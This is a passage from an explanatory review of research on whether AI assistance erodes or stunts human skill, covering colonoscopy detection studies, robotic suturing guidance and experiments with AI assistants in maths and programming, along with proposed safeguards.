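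Budzyń and colleagues raised most of these problems themselves, but they argue that the later group also included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. Adjusting for age, sex and reason for referral made almost no difference. The odds of finding an adenoma after AI were 31% lower with the adjustment and 30% lower without it. But the adjustment accounts only for recorded differences, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients.

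They also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over so short a time for reasons other than AI. That is a fair argument against a slow trend as the explanation, but it also makes it more surprising that a few weeks of part-time AI use could undo decades of practice.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that could easily be chance. If neither group's rate had changed, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, about 26 of them among the women's patients. The women had started with a high rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the centres with the highest rates.

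Even with AI running, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already weakened the doctors' unaided detection. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the doctors in those trials had lost six points of unaided skill, their original unaided rate would have been 42.7%, and the real gain from AI would be two points instead of eight. A hospital would then find fewer adenomas than before AI unless it used AI in more than three-quarters of examinations. Zhou considers this argument hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

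If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed how they searched without forgetting what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, calls this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. A habit of waiting for the AI's box could form within weeks, and might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must determine whether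 the effect is real.

### No fall in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed colonoscopies at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched similar patients, then compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

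The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when results are better than a target and falls when they are worse. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI was introduced continued to improve in examinations without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

The two kinds of examination ran side by side for three years, so a change in the centre's patients would probably have affected both. The Polish study's comparison lacked this protection. But a long trend can hide a temporary loss of skill. If doctors did worse for three months and then recovered, a study like the Polish one would show deskilling, while a three-year study might show improvement.

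Okumura and colleagues also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement may have come from ordinary practice. Their *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) accepts that the effects are difficult to separate. The team included developers of the AI system. The study excluded patients examined by novices, so it doesn't measure juniors either.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised the more awkward objection that doctors without AI had found more invasive cancers, 31 compared with 16. They suggest that the AI's boxes may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese team replies that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the patients in the two groups probably differed. That is plausible, but a steady adenoma detection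 rate doesn't prove that doctors kept every part of their skill.

### Junior endoscopists in Norway

The best evidence on junior doctors comes from a Norwegian trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used a tool called GI Genius, and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The last row of the table comes from the Norwegian trial's figures for individual doctors.

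| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| The four inexperienced doctors who did most of the later examinations | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while it was running, but not the experienced ones. The 36.3% after removal overstates how much the juniors retained. It implies that they kept over half of their gain, but the three of the seven who had found fewer polyps from the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in that phase. The other four ended almost where they had begun. After adjusting for such differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.03 for the juniors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

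That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69), but not a smaller fall. The Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so both results could be right if the true loss is modest.

The trainees stayed level, which isn't entirely reassuring. The last phase came about 17 months after the first, and people who had done so few examinations might have improved in that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who never had the AI, so it can't show whether AI taught them nothing or slowed their progress. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant link between detection and time in the study, which makes it somewhat less likely that AI slowed their progress.

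Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. In their study, doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

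### Surgical trainees guided by an expert's movements

A surgeon removing a kidney tumour with a surgical robot cuts out part of the kidney and then stitches the wound closed. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, developed a system trained on videos of 50 such operations by five senior surgeons. While a trainee stitched a pig's kidney, a red line on the screen showed where an expert's instrument would probably go next, and a yellow arrow showed the direction.

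The researchers randomly assigned 24 surgical trainees, each with under ten hours of keyhole surgery experience, to practise with or without the line. Everyone made ten attempts over seven days. The first, fifth and tenth were tests in which nobody saw the line, and the guided group saw it in the other seven.

The groups began at the same level. By the last attempt, two days after their final guided practice, the guided trainees closed the wound in 310 seconds on average, compared with 383 for the others. Their largest remaining gap was 3.5 mm, compared with 5.3 mm. Senior surgeons, who watched the videos without knowing which group was which, rated the guided trainees' technique 20.9 out of 30, compared with 17.7 for the others. The guided group did better on six of the eight measures, but not on the number of failed stitches.

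This study is direct evidence that AI can teach beginners something they can use without it, but it was a small pilot at one institution, involved no living patients, and did not test the trainees weeks later. The other trainees practised with no extra help, so an instructor pointing at the screen might have done as much good. The guided trainees rated the system relatively low for reducing their dependence on it, and still preferred to have the line.

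### Answers on request

Two sets of experiments from 2026 gave people an AI assistant that would do the whole task if asked. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. Half or slightly more had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

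| Experiment | People analysed | Correct alone, after AI | Correct alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and anyone with AI could meet that requirement by copying. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost its weakest members. In the second version, they based exclusions on a test taken before the practice. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

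The remaining difference is probably real, but it may have more to do with effort than skill, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and people who have just lost a convenient tool may be less willing to work without it. The researchers tested them straight away, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. A junior doctor with a sick patient would have much stronger reasons to keep trying.

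Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to a published account by Anthropic, an AI company, 52 mostly junior software developers spent up to 35 minutes writing programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the programs only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

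How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The 12 developers who relied on it to write or correct their code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on what they did. Another 12, who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, averaged between 65% and 86%. The pattern was similar in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where people who mainly asked for answers got 65% right afterwards, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI. More able or more interested people may ask better questions and also learn more, so these comparisons don't prove that asking for hints protects learning.

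### Why guidance helped in one case and harmed in another

The red line showed surgical trainees how to move, but they still had to make every stitch, whereas the fraction solver could do the whole problem for its users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the effect on learning depends more on who does the mental work than on the technology. The results, including those of the developers who did the thinking themselves, fit this idea reasonably well. But nobody has given the same trainees both kinds of help, and learning a hand movement may differ from learning to reason.

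Feedback may matter as much. When Liu's participants got a problem wrong, the screen showed them the correct solution. People without AI made more mistakes of their own and so received more corrections. The developers without AI also ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that fixing these taught them to find faults. A surgical trainee gets feedback from the work itself, because they can see when a wound hasn't closed.

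An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually gets no signal. AI could supply one, but it may draw a box around the polyp before the doctor has finished looking, so the doctor can't tell whether they would have found it alone. This might be why the Norwegian juniors found more polyps with AI but kept little of the gain. The support agents, by contrast, could see how customers reacted to each suggestion. Feedback from an adviser can also teach people to satisfy the adviser, which may be one reason for the fall in red alerts in Nairobi.

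The expertise reversal effect, a finding from research on teaching, offers another explanation. Help that suits a beginner can hinder a more advanced learner. A worked example lets a beginner use their limited attention to understand each step. Someone who already knows the steps has to read the example and compare it with their own method, which takes effort and teaches them little.

Guidance helped the suturing trainees, who were close to being beginners, and AI did not help Liu's participants, most of whom could already do simple fractions. But the developers were new to Trio and still learned less with AI, and in Japan the better doctors were the ones who improved. Results with the tool running also conflict. In Norway, AI helped only the juniors, but *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in which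 it helped doctors at every level. The effect may well be part of the explanation, but testing this would require an experiment that varies both the learner's experience and the type of help.

### Hints instead of answers

Giving hints has the best experimental support of the possible safeguards against skill loss. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Bastani and others in which secondary-school pupils practised maths with GPT-4. Pupils later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm. At work, this might mean an AI adviser that asks a junior doctor what else could make a patient drowsy before it names sepsis. Hints are useful in a training session, but they take time, and a doctor whose patient is deteriorating may need the answer immediately.

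Greengrass argues that software can safely remove work caused by duplicated information or a badly designed screen, because that work teaches nothing, but should leave doctors to compare diagnoses and judge whether their evidence is sufficient. He also warns against removing too much of the ordinary burden, since doctors need to learn to decide what to look at first and cope with interruptions. His central prediction, that doctors who do more of the thinking themselves while using AI will perform better without it, is still a hypothesis.

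### Safeguards that remain recommendations

The most common recommendation is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule it during routine work or in simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, recommend it for trainee endoscopists. This is sensible, but the colonoscopy studies don't show that it works. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, and their detection fell anyway. Either that much unaided practice doesn't prevent a loss of skill, or something other than AI caused the fall. The Japanese doctors also worked regularly without AI and showed no loss. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so it is unknown whether breaks from it help.

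Practice without AI can also harm patients. If AI raises detection by as much as it did in the trial that Sánchez describes, endoscopists who turn it off would find at least one adenoma in about 14 fewer patients in every 100. Practising on a simulator avoids this, as does having a senior colleague watch.

Withdrawing guidance in stages is a natural response to the expertise reversal effect. Zhou, Jia and colleagues propose fading their red line as a trainee improves, but they haven't tested this. Their trainees switched between full guidance and none on a fixed schedule. Because the trainees liked having the line, a training programme probably shouldn't let trainees decide when to give it up.

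Making people attempt a decision before they see the advice preserves some practice, but that may not be enough for them to learn. People in the nutrition experiment mentioned earlier learned nothing this way, perhaps because they only checked whether they had been right and moved on. An endoscopist could search a stretch of bowel without AI and then again with it, which would at least show them what they had missed. This would lengthen the examination, and none of the colonoscopy studies tried it.

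Testing doctors without the AI can detect skill loss, though it can't prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. For individual doctors, however, detecting a decline from ordinary patient records would take far too long. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations before and 820 after, and the Polish doctors averaged 42 and 34. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known polyps would be much faster, because every recording would contain a polyp to find.

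A good test should also include an error. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novice programmers built an application, most of them with AI. The researchers then removed the AI, introduced a fault and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. A medical version could give trainees a faulty recommendation and ask them to find the mistake.

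Greengrass argues that doctors will hide their doubts if a hospital can use records of their reasoning to judge them, so he would keep learning records separate from formal assessment. To detect never-skilling, a hospital also needs to compare its trainees with others who learned without the tool, and they will become harder to find as AI spreads.
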